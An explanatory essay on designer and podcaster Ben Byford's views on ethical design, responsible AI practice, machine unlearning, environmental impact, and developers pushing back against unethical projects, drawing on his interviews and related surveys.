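# Ben Byford on ethical design and responsible AI practice

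## Ben Byford's work and what he means by ethics

Ben Byford is a designer, developer and teacher in Bristol, England. He hosts the Machine Ethics Podcast, an interview series on technology and society that began in 2016, and runs Ethical by Design, a consultancy that advises organisations on artificial intelligence (AI). His subject is ethical design, which means considering from the start how design decisions affect users, other people and the environment. Companies more often use the term responsible AI, which refers to the policies, roles and checks that should keep an organisation's AI from doing harm. Byford works on both, and he came to them from building websites.

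### From web design to AI ethics

Between 2009 and 2018 Byford worked mainly as a freelance web designer. He often acted as the go-between for clients and development teams, according to the notes to SOUR's podcast episode *"Machine Learning Ethics" ft. Ben Byford* (2025). Some projects were large, such as Virgin.com, and many were sites for small businesses and start-ups. He also ran a co-working space for game developers around that time and co-founded Eulergy, a matchmaking service for researchers.

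Byford still makes things alongside his work on ethics. His website lists teaching in data science, design and coding for Cambridge Spark, Decoded and Ada College. It also lists machine-learning work on model training and data pipelines for Impress, a marketing toolkit for independent game makers. He co-founded a games company, Nuclear Candy Games, with friends. In 2025 SOUR described his main focus as computer games, together with discussing and writing about AI ethics.

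The podcast grew out of an interest in AI, big data and automation that Byford dates to 2015. In *Welcome to the Machine Ethics podcast*, Byford (2021) explained that he wanted to learn from people who knew more than he did, and to give something back by sharing what they told him. In the first episode, released on 8 March 2016, he asked Nick Reed of TRL, a British transport research organisation, how the UK was testing automated cars. He returned to driverless cars that year in episodes with Lucy McCormick on the law and Matthew Channon on insurance. The podcast's range has since widened considerably. Episode 119, published on 1 December 2026, deals with AI jargon and the people it leaves behind.

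Byford says he hopes the Machine Ethics Podcast will promote debate and foster the production of technology, particularly decision-making algorithms, that promotes "human ideals". He does not name these ideals. Since he mentions production, his intended audience includes people who make technology as well as the general public.

He announced the consultancy in July 2018, in the notes to episode 21, as a service for companies that wanted to implement responsible AI. According to his current standard biography, he and a team help organisations "make better AI decisions" by drawing on experience in design, technology, business, data, sociology and philosophy. A potential client would learn little about their method from this list. He has also advised from inside the UK company Methods, which introduced him as its "AI Ethics Consultant" when he went on the HumAIn podcast to discuss contact tracing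 during the Covid pandemic, so he held the role around 2020. Byford's own website lists Methods as a client, so he may well have worked there on contract.

### Ethics as steering

Byford's website includes an essay called "What is ethics?", which he introduces as a piece about ethics in the abstract, the point of it, and how people can use it for better futures. He also took up the question in February 2023, when he chaired a panel for the Data Science Festival that Byford, Joseph and colleagues published as *AI, ethics and the future* (2023).

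Alice Thwaite, a philosopher on the panel who works with businesses, had just defined ethics as the study of how to live. She said it includes both avoiding harm and creating structures in which people can thrive. She added that Western philosophers disagree over whether to judge the action itself, its consequences or the virtue of the person acting.

Byford did not pick a side. He replied that people are building the future in a certain direction and could be building it in a different one, which could be bad. They use ethical thinking "to steer it over this way some more", and their task is to get the best situation they can from the options they have. He hoped that "best" would mean more than profit, and listed social good, cohesion, wellness and flourishing, which he called "all these interesting words".

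Byford describes ethics from a maker's point of view, in terms of what ethical thinking does for someone with decisions to make. This implies fairly directly that if several futures are open, a designer who accepts the default has still helped to choose one, and that ethical thinking is useful while the alternatives are still easy to adopt. The account is much weaker as a guide to choosing. Profit and social good often conflict, as can social cohesion and a particular person's wellbeing. Byford offered no way of ranking them, and he called the steering idea only "one of the ways" he likes to think about ethics. His talk of good outcomes sounds consequentialist, but one answer he gave as chair is too little evidence to assign him a moral theory.

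In August 2018 Byford interviewed Derek Leben, a philosopher who had written a book on designing moral algorithms, and in the episode notes he called John Rawls's original position one of his favourite ethical thought experiments. Rawls asked what rules people would agree to for their society if they did not know which place in it they would occupy. Someone could test a product the same way by asking if they would accept it without knowing whether they would be the buyer, the worker who labelled the training data, or a bystander whom the system fails to recognise. That would make "flourishing" a more demanding standard. Byford does not say in the notes, however, that he uses the thought experiment with clients.

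The harder problem with the steering picture is who "we" refers to, and Byford seems aware of it. At the same 2023 panel, an audience member asked who checks the checkers, and Byford took up the question. He pointed out that the companies behind text and image generators filter what their systems produce, so they have the authority to decide what to remove and what to keep. Nearly three years later, he tried out a more comforting idea on a guest, that the people who run technology companies are still people and would presumably want to do good for people. He dropped it almost at once, saying it "doesn't really carry" when a small segment of people are doing good for themselves. He had no ready answer about who should do the steering instead.

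### Machine ethics, product design and company practice

The podcast's title can mislead a newcomer because machine ethics is also an academic field, the study of whether and how machines themselves could make moral decisions. Byford has said that he named the podcast before he realised the field existed, and he then became very interested in it. At the 2023 panel he described it as "how do you program ethics" and listed it among the "fringe things" that captivate him, along with machine consciousness and simulation theory. He distinguished these from the "here and now" work of taking an idea through a data-science pipeline and turning it into a service.

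That everyday work includes two further subjects, the ethics of designing a product and responsible AI as company practice. Byford moves among all three in conversation, and they are easy to confuse. The example of a driverless car helps distinguish them.

In machine ethics the question is whether the car itself could make the right choice when it cannot protect everyone. The notes to the Leben interview mention one approach, maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst-off person does best. If braking gives a pedestrian a 50% chance of survival and the passenger 99%, while swerving gives the pedestrian 75% and the passenger 70%, maximin favours swerving because its lowest figure is 70% rather than 50%. A rule that maximised the expected number of survivors would favour braking, with 1.49 expected survivors against 1.45 for swerving. A programmer can write either rule in a few lines,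 but choosing between them is a moral problem, and in this example a human being has already decided it before the car leaves the factory.

Some philosophers think a car that follows such a rule is still not a moral agent. In *Moral Agents with Jen Semler*, Byford and Semler (2026) discussed what else it would need to be one. Semler, a philosopher at Cornell Tech in New York, defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action that acts for reasons, can have obligations and can bear responsibility. She argues that a machine could in principle meet this standard without being conscious, but it would have to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them and decide. The only sure way she knows to produce a moral agent is to have a child and raise it, and she thinks no existing AI system comes close to being one.

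Byford found that answer "very unsatisfying" as a designer and as someone more interested in practical implementation. "We can't design it," he said. "We have to grow it almost." He did see one advantage in growing an artificial agent, since its makers could then copy it. He also worried about checking the result. A neural network has no separate moral part that an engineer can point to, and it is very hard to tell afterwards whether the system weighed the considerations or simply reproduced a pattern in its data. Semler was more hopeful about checking. She replied that researchers can already probe a model's internal representations and test whether the model picks out what matters morally with any consistency. She said she did not know how to build a moral agent in the first place.

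Semler's argument makes it difficult for a practical designer to treat machine ethics as a fringe concern. People want AI systems to work without constant supervision, and most decisions worth handing over have some moral content, so a system that works alone will make moral decisions whether or not it is any good at them. If nobody can build a true moral agent, companies must either release the systems anyway and accept the harm, or limit what they do on their own. Both are decisions for the people who make and sell the car, so they fall within Byford's main area of work.

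In product design, then, the question is what the makers should build, and with whom in mind. In *Socio-technical systems with Lisa Talia Moretti*, Byford and Moretti (2024) discussed how values get into a product. Moretti is a digital sociologist who studies how technology changes society. Byford told her that a team makes some decisions explicitly, while other things "just happened" because of the process or the values of the people in the room. A driverless car, for example, reflects both what its makers discussed and what they overlooked. They might debate for weeks how it should behave at a crossing, but never discuss how well its sensors detect a person in a wheelchair if nobody on the team uses one and no step in the process prompts the question.

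Responsible AI concerns the organisation around the car, including who can stop a release, who reads reports of near misses, and who answers to a family after a crash. Byford described this work to Moretti as bringing ethical thinking, processes, governance and legal requirements into a company to support what it does. He was making fun of the ethics specialist who sits in a corner and occasionally raises a hand to say "bias". A firm can do well in one of these areas and badly in another. For example, it may employ thoughtful designers but have nobody who acts on incident reports, or it may have a full set of committees and still approve a car that should never have gone beyond the design stage.

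Byford has become more pessimistic about company practice. At the 2023 panel he polled the audience, found that many people were talking about ethics inside their organisations, and took this as a sign that businesses were paying attention. The respondents had signed up for a webinar on AI ethics, so he can't have learned much from the poll about businesses in general. In his conversation with Semler, recorded in November 2025, he said that the big push for responsible AI had, for him, "completely gone out the window" with generative AI, the systems that produce text and images. He hoped the industry would come back to it. He cited no figures on either occasion, and both remarks are best read as the impressions of someone who talks to many people in the field.

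### Reading a host's questions

Byford has made most of his public comments while interviewing guests on his podcast. He has also spoken on panels, given talks and published articles on his website, though he has written little long-form argument. He has been the guest in some interviews, including the HumAIn Podcast's *How to Repair Trust and Enable Ethics by Design for Machine Learning*, the SOUR episode, and a November 2023 episode of Solutions From The Multiverse.

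Byford's questions to guests are weak evidence of his own views, because a good host will float ideas he does not hold. The topics in an episode summary are weaker evidence still. The summary of a 2022 episode with Reid Blackman, who writes on AI ethics strategy, includes "machine ethics as a fools errand", which should not be read as Byford's opinion. Some of his questions do lean clearly towards one answer. In a question to Semler about COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, he suggested that people might still want a human being to decide on bail, "probably without help", even if the system were "the best system ever". His clearest statements tend to come when he says "for me" or "as a designer", and in the few minutes at the end of an episode when he talks to listeners alone. After the Semler interview he used that time to apologise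 for his "wonky questions" and say he wished he could do it again.

Byford also has a commercial interest. He sells advice on responsible AI, mentions his consultancy on the podcast, and takes sponsorship. Airia, which sells an AI platform, sponsored the Semler episode. This doesn't make his judgement wrong, but when he says companies need more help with ethics, he is talking about a service he sells.

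## Building ethics into the design of a product

A product's makers choose some of its values, while others, as Byford put it to Lisa Talia Moretti, "just happened". The unchosen values are harder to deal with because a team can't review a decision it doesn't know it has made.

Moretti's research on British government services offers an example. The UK has no national identity card, as Byford and Moretti discussed, so services ask people to prove who they are with a passport or driving licence. Yet millions of people don't drive or travel, or have let their documents expire. A team whose members all have both documents might build a sign-up page that requires a photo of one, without considering people who have neither. A reviewer who arrives a week before launch might check the encryption, privacy notice and storage period, and approve the page. If the reviewer does spot the problem, fixing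 it would require a new way of verifying identity, staff to run it and probably a later launch.

The main reason to treat ethics as part of design is that alternatives become expensive once the team has built the product. A final check is still worth having because it can catch faults, and an outsider may notice assumptions the team shares.

Addressing ethics early can delay experiments if it brings in formal governance too soon. Moretti has seen teams face meetings, paperwork and risk registers before they could try a small prototype, in a controlled setting, to find out if an idea was technically possible. She would rather teach teams the organisation's principles, trust them to work within those, and bring in formal governance when there is enough information to decide whether to go ahead. On that view, designers should ask ethical questions from the first day but can seek approval later.

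### Beyond what the law requires

The HumAIn interview of December 2020 includes an argument that designers should do more than comply with the law. The show notes do not mark who is speaking, so parts of the argument may be the host's rather than Byford's. The GDPR, a data protection law, requires builders to obtain consent, state what they will use data for, and give people access to their data and a way to delete it. According to the argument, a product can satisfy these rules and still serve shareholders more than users, so designers must also ask what is equitable and useful.

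The opening premise slightly overstates the law, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. A company can also rely on a contract, for instance, or on its own "legitimate interests" if people's rights do not outweigh them. But correcting the premise helps the argument, because the law leaves builders more choice than the premise implies.

The step from shareholders to designers needs more support. A fitness app could explain its data use clearly, delete records on request, and still push users towards whatever makes them open it most often. Unless users who dislike this have somewhere else to go, the designer can't claim to owe them nothing more because they are free to leave. Moretti has found that many younger people know something bad could happen to their data and hand it over anyway, because they see no other option. Their consent may be legally valid,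 but it is poor evidence that the product serves them.

Contact tracing was an example of this in 2020. Methods, where Byford then worked, presented the interview as a discussion of people freely giving up their data and trusting a third party with it. Moretti's research finds that people become more hesitant to share their data as they learn more about its value and possible misuse, so a team that explains itself honestly may get fewer sign-ups. She attributes much of this hesitancy to organisations that have never told people how they will use and protect data, or what they will not do with it, which leaves people to learn from headlines.

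One objection to the argument is that "equitable" is too vague to guide design. The team with the sign-up page could offer everyone the same form, spend extra money on people without documents, or make the service faster for the majority. Each choice is arguably fair, and the team can't tell from the word "equitable" which is best.

Making a product useful can also conflict with making it ethical. Byford, who is interested in user experience, suggested to Moretti that the government "should just know who we are", since citizens already have a national insurance number. This would save people from repeatedly proving their identity. Moretti explained that departments hold different information about each person, that a board controls access to the national insurance data, and that agreements to share data can take many months. Some people think this separation blocks better services, while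 others think it is a very good thing. Byford was asking a question and did not press the point, but the exchange shows how easily a designer's wish to remove friction can conflict with a safeguard that other people value.

### The face-tracking example

Replacing the general word with questions about a particular product partly answers the charge of vagueness. The HumAIn interview does this for a face-tracking system, with questions about where the data goes, whether the system anonymises it, whether the system restricts people's movement, where a human intervenes, and when the system works well enough. The shopping centre below, with cameras at its doors, is only an illustration.

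The team has to decide where the data will go before it buys the cameras, because some models can't process images themselves. If the cameras do the processing and send out only a count of visitors, a thief who breaks into the central server gets only those counts. If they send video to a supplier, the owner has to know who can watch it, how long the supplier keeps it and whether the supplier trains other products on it.

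*Does the system anonymise it?* Removing names is not enough. Face recognition turns an image into a list of numbers for comparing faces, so anyone with a named photograph of the same person may be able to identify them. A centre that only wants to know how busy it is can avoid this problem by never creating these lists.

*Does it restrict movement?* A system can restrict movement openly by locking a door, or less visibly by sending a guard to follow somebody. People who expect to be followed may stay away altogether, and the reason would not be clear from visitor numbers.

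*Where does a person intervene?* A guard can correct a mistake if they see the two images, have time to compare them and are allowed to ignore the alert. If the guard gets only a buzz and a location, the company could still truthfully report that a person makes the final decision, but the guard couldn't correct a mistake.

*When does it work well enough?* Suppose 20,000 people visit in a day and ten are on a list of known shoplifters. The system picks out nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 20 people. The supplier can advertise that 99.9% of innocent visitors pass without trouble, but more than two-thirds of the 29 alerts the guards receive are wrong.

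The average can also hide who bears the errors. If the false alarm rate is 0.05% for four-fifths of visitors and 0.3% for the remaining fifth, the overall rate is still 0.1%, but 12 of the 20 wrongful alerts fall on that fifth. A team can therefore measure whether the system is "equitable" and argue about the result, though the measurements don't settle how many wrongful stops are acceptable or who should decide.

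The question of whether to build a system at all comes before its design. At the panel that Byford and colleagues published in 2023, the chair recalled a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, in which entrants had to match the faces of people who were related. The transcript has no speaker labels, but judging by the context, the chair is Byford. He found the contest interesting on its face, but came to think it "very dubious" after looking at who was running and funding it, and how little they disclosed about where the data came from and how the research would later be used. He asked whether people could challenge the contest's existence.

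Alice Thwaite, the philosopher on the panel, took a firmer line, saying that nobody should deploy facial recognition except for narrow, contained uses such as spotting the early signs of a stroke. Byford said only that some technologies may be too detrimental, and that on a utilitarian view the bad outcomes sometimes outweigh the good. His position requires judging each case separately. The weakness of this approach is that a team can answer all five design questions carefully without noticing that it never asked whether the technology should be used at all.

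### Deleting data from a trained model

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. It is easy to remove a row from a database, but hard to remove what a model has learned from that row. Moretti compared it to taking the eggs out of a baked cake, where you have to make a new cake without them. In practice, she said, people who do not want Meta to train on their data need to opt out before the training begins.

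Byford replied that there was progress in "selective forgetting". He had raised the idea at the 2023 panel too, suggesting that engineers might train a model against a person's data. Sophia Davies, a physicist who leads climate innovation work at the consultancy BCG, likened this to noise cancelling. The technique he described to Moretti is gradient ascent, one of the simplest forms of machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.

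It runs ordinary training in reverse. In ordinary training a model makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss, L, measures how wrong it was. The computer then works out the gradient, ∇L, which describes how the loss would change if each of the model's internal numbers, or parameters, rose slightly. It moves the parameters, θ, a small step of size η in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

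To make the model forget, engineers gather the data to remove, compute the gradient of the loss on that data alone, L_f, and step the other way:

θ ← θ + η∇L_f(θ)

They repeat this until the model does badly enough on the data in question. For example, a language model might give a 90% probability to a woman's real phone number when given her name. Its loss, usually the negative logarithm of that probability, would be about 0.11. If gradient ascent drives the probability down to 1%, the loss climbs to about 4.6. The loss has no upper limit, so the method has no built-in stopping point.

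Byford saw the danger. He told Moretti he did not know enough to say if the process was "actually breaking the whole thing", which would leave a smashed and useless cake. The mathematics shows when this happens. Call the loss on everything the model should remember L_r. After one small step of forgetting, that loss changes by roughly

η∇L_r · ∇L_f

The product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, meaning the model uses the same parameters in the same way for both sets of data. Forgetting then makes the model worse at things it should still do well. In a face-recognition model, removing one woman's photographs could reduce its accuracy on people who resemble her. If the training data contained few such people, honouring one person's right to deletion might make the service worse for the whole group.

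Engineers can limit the harm by training on both sets at once to minimize L_r − λL_f, where λ is the weight given to forgetting. This makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose λ.

Moretti accepted that engineers could steer a model towards different outputs, but said they could not isolate one person's data and remove it. Byford largely agreed, adding "not unless the data was present like that in the first place", which he said is usually not the case. They therefore disagree less than it first appears, and the remaining difference depends on what counts as forgetting. Gradient ascent may be enough to stop a chatbot giving out a phone number, although a reworded question or further training can bring the suppressed answer back. Removing the data's influence means making the model behave like one that never saw the data, which retraining without it guarantees. Comparing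 an unlearned model with a retrained one would be a good test, but a company that had already paid for the retrained model would use that one instead.

Davies also said at the panel that taking one face out of millions might make no difference to what a model produces. She is probably right about common patterns, but a rare fact such as a phone number is different, because a model may have learned it from a single page.

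Byford's aside about how the data was "present" is more useful to a designer than the method he was explaining. A team can leave personal records out of training and keep them in a database that the model looks up when it answers, where they can be deleted in the ordinary way. It can also divide the training data into ten parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. A deletion request then means retraining one model on a tenth of the data, though the product may be less accurate because each model learns from less. These choices are open only before training, and a company that promises deletion without making one of them may find that keeping the promise costs more than it is willing to pay.

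Byford has not claimed expertise in this. At the end of his exchange with Moretti, he asked anyone who knew more than they did to get in touch.

### The environment as a design criterion

Byford's definition of ethical design includes the environment. In his article "Environmental Practices for the Games Industry", he recommends ways for anyone who works in games, his own trade, to cut carbon. He also devoted the podcast's hundredth episode, *100. DeepDive* (Byford, Smith and colleagues, 2025), to the subject, which he said he had long hoped to do. Byford narrates the episode, but four guests do most of the talking, so the criteria below are the guests'.

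Hannah Smith of the Green Web Foundation, which works on the environmental effects of the internet, named three resources that digital technology uses: energy, the raw materials in chips and servers, and water. She said making equipment matters at least as much as using it in terms of energy. Boris Gamazaychikov, head of AI sustainability at the software company Salesforce, cited Google's study of its own AI chips, which attributed around 10 to 20% of carbon emissions to manufacturing and the rest to operation. They may both be right, since Smith was talking about digital equipment in general and Gamazaychikov about one company's AI hardware. For a design team, making the product run on old devices helps most if manufacturing has the larger impact, while a smaller model and cleaner electricity help more if operation does.

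The guests' practical advice is mostly about how systems are run. Smith suggested hosting in regions that already run on renewable power, and training when demand on the grid is low, because the electricity then tends to be cleaner. Gamazaychikov described a researcher's report that a model with a thousand parameters had beaten a leading general model with a trillion at one task, though he could not remember which. He also helped create the AI Energy Score, which measures how much energy models use when they answer. He compared a company that buys AI without such figures to one that buys a fleet of vehicles without knowing how much fuel they burn.

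A game's energy use can be awkward to account for. A studio that wants characters to hold conversations can write the lines in advance, call a large model in a data centre, or run a small model on the player's own machine. The small model might well use less energy in total, but the player would pay for the electricity. A studio that measured only its own servers would therefore overstate the improvement.

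Will Alpine, who spent four years at Microsoft and now campaigns on the emissions that technology enables, argued that such measurements leave out the larger effect. He said that a few deals in which oil and gas companies used AI to find and extract more fuel led to extra emissions many times Microsoft's whole operational footprint. If he is right, an efficient model running on renewable power could pass every test in the previous two paragraphs and still do great harm because of how its buyer uses it. Mél Hogan, a media scholar at Queen's University in Canada, would go further and have companies certify themselves as free of AI.

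Byford did not take sides between improving AI and refusing it. He made his clearest proposal a few months earlier, after the Moretti interview, when he suggested that contracts between organisations could set environmental terms, covering carbon, processing and bandwidth, as well as ethical ones. He said this "would be great", but gave no limits or units. Such a clause would depend on suppliers publishing their energy use, which Smith described as the most useful change the industry could make.

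### How his approach compares with his guests' methods

Byford has interviewed several people who teach more formal ways of doing this work. Byford and Umbrello (2021), in *57. Value Sensitive Design with Steven Umbrello*, discussed value sensitive design, in which designers identify the people a technology affects, study what those people value, and test technical options against those values. They also discussed how to fit the method into agile development, where teams build software in short cycles. Machine learning makes the method harder to apply. According to Ganapini (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and his co-author Ibo van de Poel argue that the method needs changes for AI, including a set of AI-specific principles.

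Marc Steen, a research scientist at the Dutch research organisation TNO, has a shorter procedure. On Routledge's blog, he explained that a team first identifies what might go wrong and cause harm, then discusses these issues internally and with people outside the organisation, and finally makes decisions based on what it heard, ideally repeating the cycle. Steen calls ethics the steering wheel of a project, an image very close to the one Byford used at the 2023 panel. Three months later, in *77. Doing Ethics with Marc Steen*, Byford and Steen (2023) discussed the three steps and the mistaken idea that ethics is just compliance or a roadblock.

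Nothing in the published summaries suggests that Byford endorses either method. His own approach is closer to Steen's, since both involve asking questions about a particular project. Unlike the face-tracking questions, Steen's method includes a stage for hearing from outsiders and a stage at which somebody has to decide. Value sensitive design involves more research before anyone writes code, which would be more likely to identify the people without passports, but a small studio may not be able to afford it.

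Other episodes suggest how he might fill the gaps. The introduction to the Machine Ethics Podcast's *78. Design and AI with Nadia Piet* mentions design after deployment, which matters for systems whose faults appear only in use. In 2025 he spoke to Pinar Guvenc about co-design, in which the people who will live with a product help to shape it, and the Machine Ethics Podcast lists "talking to diverse people" among their topics. That kind of work needs someone who can translate between engineers and everyone else. When SOUR introduced him as a guest in May 2025, it said he prides himself on cutting through jargon so that the two groups can work together.

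## What individual designers and developers should do

In their 2024 conversation, Byford and Moretti discussed what makes a team willing to ask careful questions about a product when the answers are inconvenient. Moretti thought it depended partly on luck, and on how much autonomy the team has and how confident it feels about putting its own values ahead of the organisation's. Byford said that anyone who sees something happening that they dislike should push back, because they have an opportunity to change it. Doing so "might be a little bit horrible for you", he said, but a product that ends up in people's pockets could affect millions.

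Byford was searching for words, and his appeal lasts less than a minute, but it gives three reasons for people on a product team to speak up about problems. They can see a problem before it affects the public, and they can sometimes do something about it. Since the product may have millions of users, a small improvement for each of them also adds up to more than the objector is likely to lose.

Suppose an app with two million users will share their locations by default, and one developer's objection raises the chance of a safer default by one percentage point. On average the objection protects 20,000 people, which is surely worth an unpleasant meeting. But this estimate depends on that one percentage point. If a colleague would have raised the problem anyway, or the manager will never give way, the objection does nothing for users. Scale also increases the company's resistance, so the objections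 that would do the most good may be the hardest to win. If location data earns £1 per user each year, the safer default costs this company £2 million a year, compared with £2,000 for a company with 2,000 users.

### Who notices a problem

Plenty of engineers notice ethical problems. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them. Asked an open question about whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, 17 engineers wrote about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. One described sending a marketing platform what people had typed into a sign-up form before they submitted it. The respondents chose to take part because they had concerns to report, so the survey can't show how common such concerns are.

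The makeup of a team also seems to affect which ethical concerns it notices. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners and found that women, people of colour and disabled people reported ethical concerns more often than others. Practitioners from marginalised groups also felt more able to deal with these concerns. But more than half the sample were either white men from the global North or Black women from the global South, so some of the difference may come from where people work.

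Byford's test for pushing back sets a low bar, since a person only has to dislike something. According to *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026), the values of AI developers differ significantly from those of the wider public. A developer might object to an age check that most parents want. Jess Smith, then a PhD student studying fairness in recommendation systems, described a similar difficulty on the podcast. The people who receive recommendations and the people whose work is recommended usually want conflicting things, as she and Byford discussed in *48. Jessie Smith co-designing AI* (Byford and Smith, 2020). An engineer who stood up for musicians on Spotify could make the service worse for listeners. Disliking a feature is a good reason to stop and ask the people it affects, but a poor reason to insist on getting one's way. Byford's wording allows for this, since a person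 can push back and still accept a different decision.

### When pushing back works

Byford conceded that people on a team may not know whether they are in a "place of power" and may feel they are just making a product, but then told them they had the opportunity to change things. Only some do, and interviews by Widder and colleagues suggest that much depends on how far a concern threatens the organisation's goals.

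One engineer found a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes. Several high-profile accidents had already made everybody nervous, so the firm investigated at once and traced the fault to a data-entry error. The same engineer had much less success when he was told to round down the map coordinates that decided whether a property qualified for flood insurance. He saw that this would wrongly deny some people insurance, and suggested that the software return "maybe" for properties on the boundary so that someone could check them. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer worked for a payday lender and objected to the whole business. He saw no point in raising this with the founders because he would have been asking them to close the company.

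Byford's claim that people can change things is therefore strongest when the company already wants what the engineer wants. Engineers can sometimes give the company a practical reason to agree. One researcher on a project to identify people from their faces was worried about bias and surveillance. He persuaded his managers to switch to checking whether two pictures showed the same person, largely by pointing out that the team had too few people for the harder task of identification. But if a manager later hired more people, they could reasonably reopen the question.

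Developers can go beyond arguing and refuse to do the work. A man working on hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update, and management reconsidered. Other refusals protected the engineer's conscience more than the public. One respondent moved to another project and admitted that this had not stopped the first one. Another turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wondered if it would have been better to take the job and do it badly. Byford's argument is based on the people a developer helps, so by his own standard leaving achieves little unless the developer is hard to replace. In a few cases the developer was, and the project probably ended when they left.

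*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a more recent survey of 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley, conducted in mid-2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. If pressured to build something that could restrict people's freedoms, such as a security feature that could be used to watch citizens, 74% said they would build it and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. The sample was not representative and the situation was hypothetical. People also like to look principled in surveys, so the real rate of compliance could be higher.

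The 74% may include people who would object, be overruled and then build the feature, which is compatible with what Byford asks. More worrying for him, more than half of the respondents at social media companies said they would build it "without significant objection". Millions of people carry these companies' products, so his argument from scale should be most persuasive there. But developers may see little use in arguing if they think the boss has already decided, and 81% of the whole sample said that the personal beliefs of the chief executive or founder influenced their products a fair amount or a great deal.

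### Who bears the risk

A successful objection benefits users, but the employee who raises it bears the consequences. In *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, Widder (2022) told fellow engineers that they could "vote with [their] feet" because their skills were in demand and they could find other work with little or no loss of pay. He also asked readers to fill in a survey about their ethical concerns. But in the study he and his colleagues published the next year, respondents who had found it hard to act mentioned having a family to support, high prices and "money". An interviewee explained that Indian engineers on American H-1B work visas often have to find a new job very quickly or leave the country.

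Some had suffered more than Byford's "a little bit horrible" suggests. A director told one man in the aid sector that his career there was pretty much over. The engineer in the flood-insurance case, who left several jobs over ethical concerns, was once so distressed that he threw up in the car park before work. By February 2026 the job market had made some people more cautious still. Andrew Duca, who founded a crypto tax company, said in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) that developers now worry about whether they could get another job. He also thought many ignore ethical problems because their salaries are high. His advice to rally colleagues first, so as not to seem like a "complainer", is sensible, though it comes from an employer.

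Byford did not answer this objection when he made the appeal. He acknowledged the sacrifice and weighed it against the millions who might benefit. Their benefit may justify the sacrifice, but the same people still bear it. He also did not distinguish between a senior designer with savings and a junior developer whose visa depends on the job. It would be fairer to expect more from the designer, who risks less and is more likely to be heard.

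Byford came closer to an answer three months after the Moretti episode came out, when he talked to Rachel Coldicutt, who runs the research consultancy Careful Industries. In *98. Careful technology with Rachel Coldicutt* (Byford and Coldicutt, 2025), she proposed a movement of progressive technologists that would work almost like a union. Byford liked the idea and described one of his own, which he said he was mentioning for the first time: workers who care about the environment would join unions and press for change across their industries. He thought it unfair to tell people to use less electricity at home when most of them spend their days in businesses that could do more. He also liked the idea of "some loose association" of responsible technologists.

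A group can protect its members because a company can replace one objector more easily than forty. Byford, though, talked about unions as a way to change industries, and didn't say what a union would do for a member whose manager threatened to fire them. Organising is also hard to start. Coldicutt had failed to get funding for her movement, and said that people doing this work compete with one another for tiny amounts of money. One engineer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed had tried to organise a union and found he was doing it alone.

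Byford seems to think it unfair to hold people responsible for things they can't control. When he and Smith discussed a self-driving test car that had killed a pedestrian in Arizona, he found it strange to blame the person behind the wheel. The system was supposed to work without help, then suddenly failed to, and it was "almost like they were set up to fail". He admitted that he "flipflops" between thinking responsibility for AI is a big issue and thinking it isn't one at all. The same sympathy could extend to a developer who is expected to stop a product that their managers have chosen. Moretti made that case in her interview, where she wanted to take some pressure off designers, who can point out a problem but often need colleagues elsewhere in the organisation to fix it.

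### Teaching people to reflect

In his conversation with Smith, Byford also argued for starting earlier, with more reflection, debate and ethics in developers' training. He asked how developers could be expected to "make good things if we're not enabling them to do that". He re-recorded his half of the conversation afterwards because his audio had failed, so these lines may be more considered than his usual remarks. The HumAIn interview, from the following month, includes a similar case for teaching future makers of technology to reflect on how their decisions affect people and the environment.

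Smith had seen the gap as a student. One morning she learned in her data science class to write a web scraper, a program that collects information from websites without asking permission. That afternoon, her ethics class explained why scraping could be wrong, but the 30 or so other students from the morning weren't there. When she later taught an introductory computing course, she put ethics into every assignment. By her own account, the students learned just as much coding and enjoyed the real-life examples most. Byford thought this was a really good idea. He complained that British students tend to stay inside the "bubble" of their subject, and mentioned Miranda Mowbray's ethics teaching for computer scientists at Bristol as an encouraging exception.

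He suggested that students think about their grandparents, their spouse and other people they love, who could be affected if a project "turned into a big thing". The advice is easy to remember and makes a large number of users feel real, but it works less well for considering users unlike anyone the student knows.

Voluntary courses have another weakness, which Byford raised with Moretti. Elements of AI is the University of Helsinki's online introduction to AI, but people have to go to the website and want to learn. "No one's pushing you to do these things," he said. Those who sign up are likely to be interested already, while developers who have never thought about any of this keep working as they did before. Byford did not tell Moretti that such courses should be compulsory, but he had agreed with Smith that students should learn powerful techniques and reflection together, which would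 reach everyone in the class.

Education mostly helps people see problems, and many of the engineers described above could already see them. The man who objected to the flood-insurance software had lost belongings in a flood himself. Widder and colleagues cite a review of university technology ethics courses by Casey Fiesler and her co-authors, which found that the main aim seemed to be teaching students to recognise ethical issues. Fewer than a quarter of the courses dealt with capitalism, financial models, marketing or pricing. Widder and his colleagues would add practical lessons in negotiating with managers, choosing an employer and organising with other workers. Byford's case for reflection would be stronger if it included these lessons, because graduates who have learned only to notice harm may still build the product and just feel worse about it.

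Byford is well placed to try Smith's approach, since he teaches data science, design and coding. He also gives talks and runs workshops, though he told Coldicutt little about what he covers in them. When she complained that clients expect ethics work to be free, and recalled someone telling her it had never occurred to them that she would need paying, Byford brought up "the amount of free labour that I do". He said he did it partly for promotion and partly to pass on what he knew, but "I also need to live". In his closing remarks he called it troubling that people don't necessarily treat ethics as real work.

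Employees who keep pushing back are often doing unpaid ethics work on top of their jobs. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes emotional and moral fatigue among practitioners who repeatedly raise concerns about fairness in organisations that reward speed and performance. It recommends that employers make ethical discussion part of ordinary work and let people speak up without fear of retribution, so that a product's safety doesn't depend on one person's endurance.

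## Why company principles fail to reach products, and what companies should do

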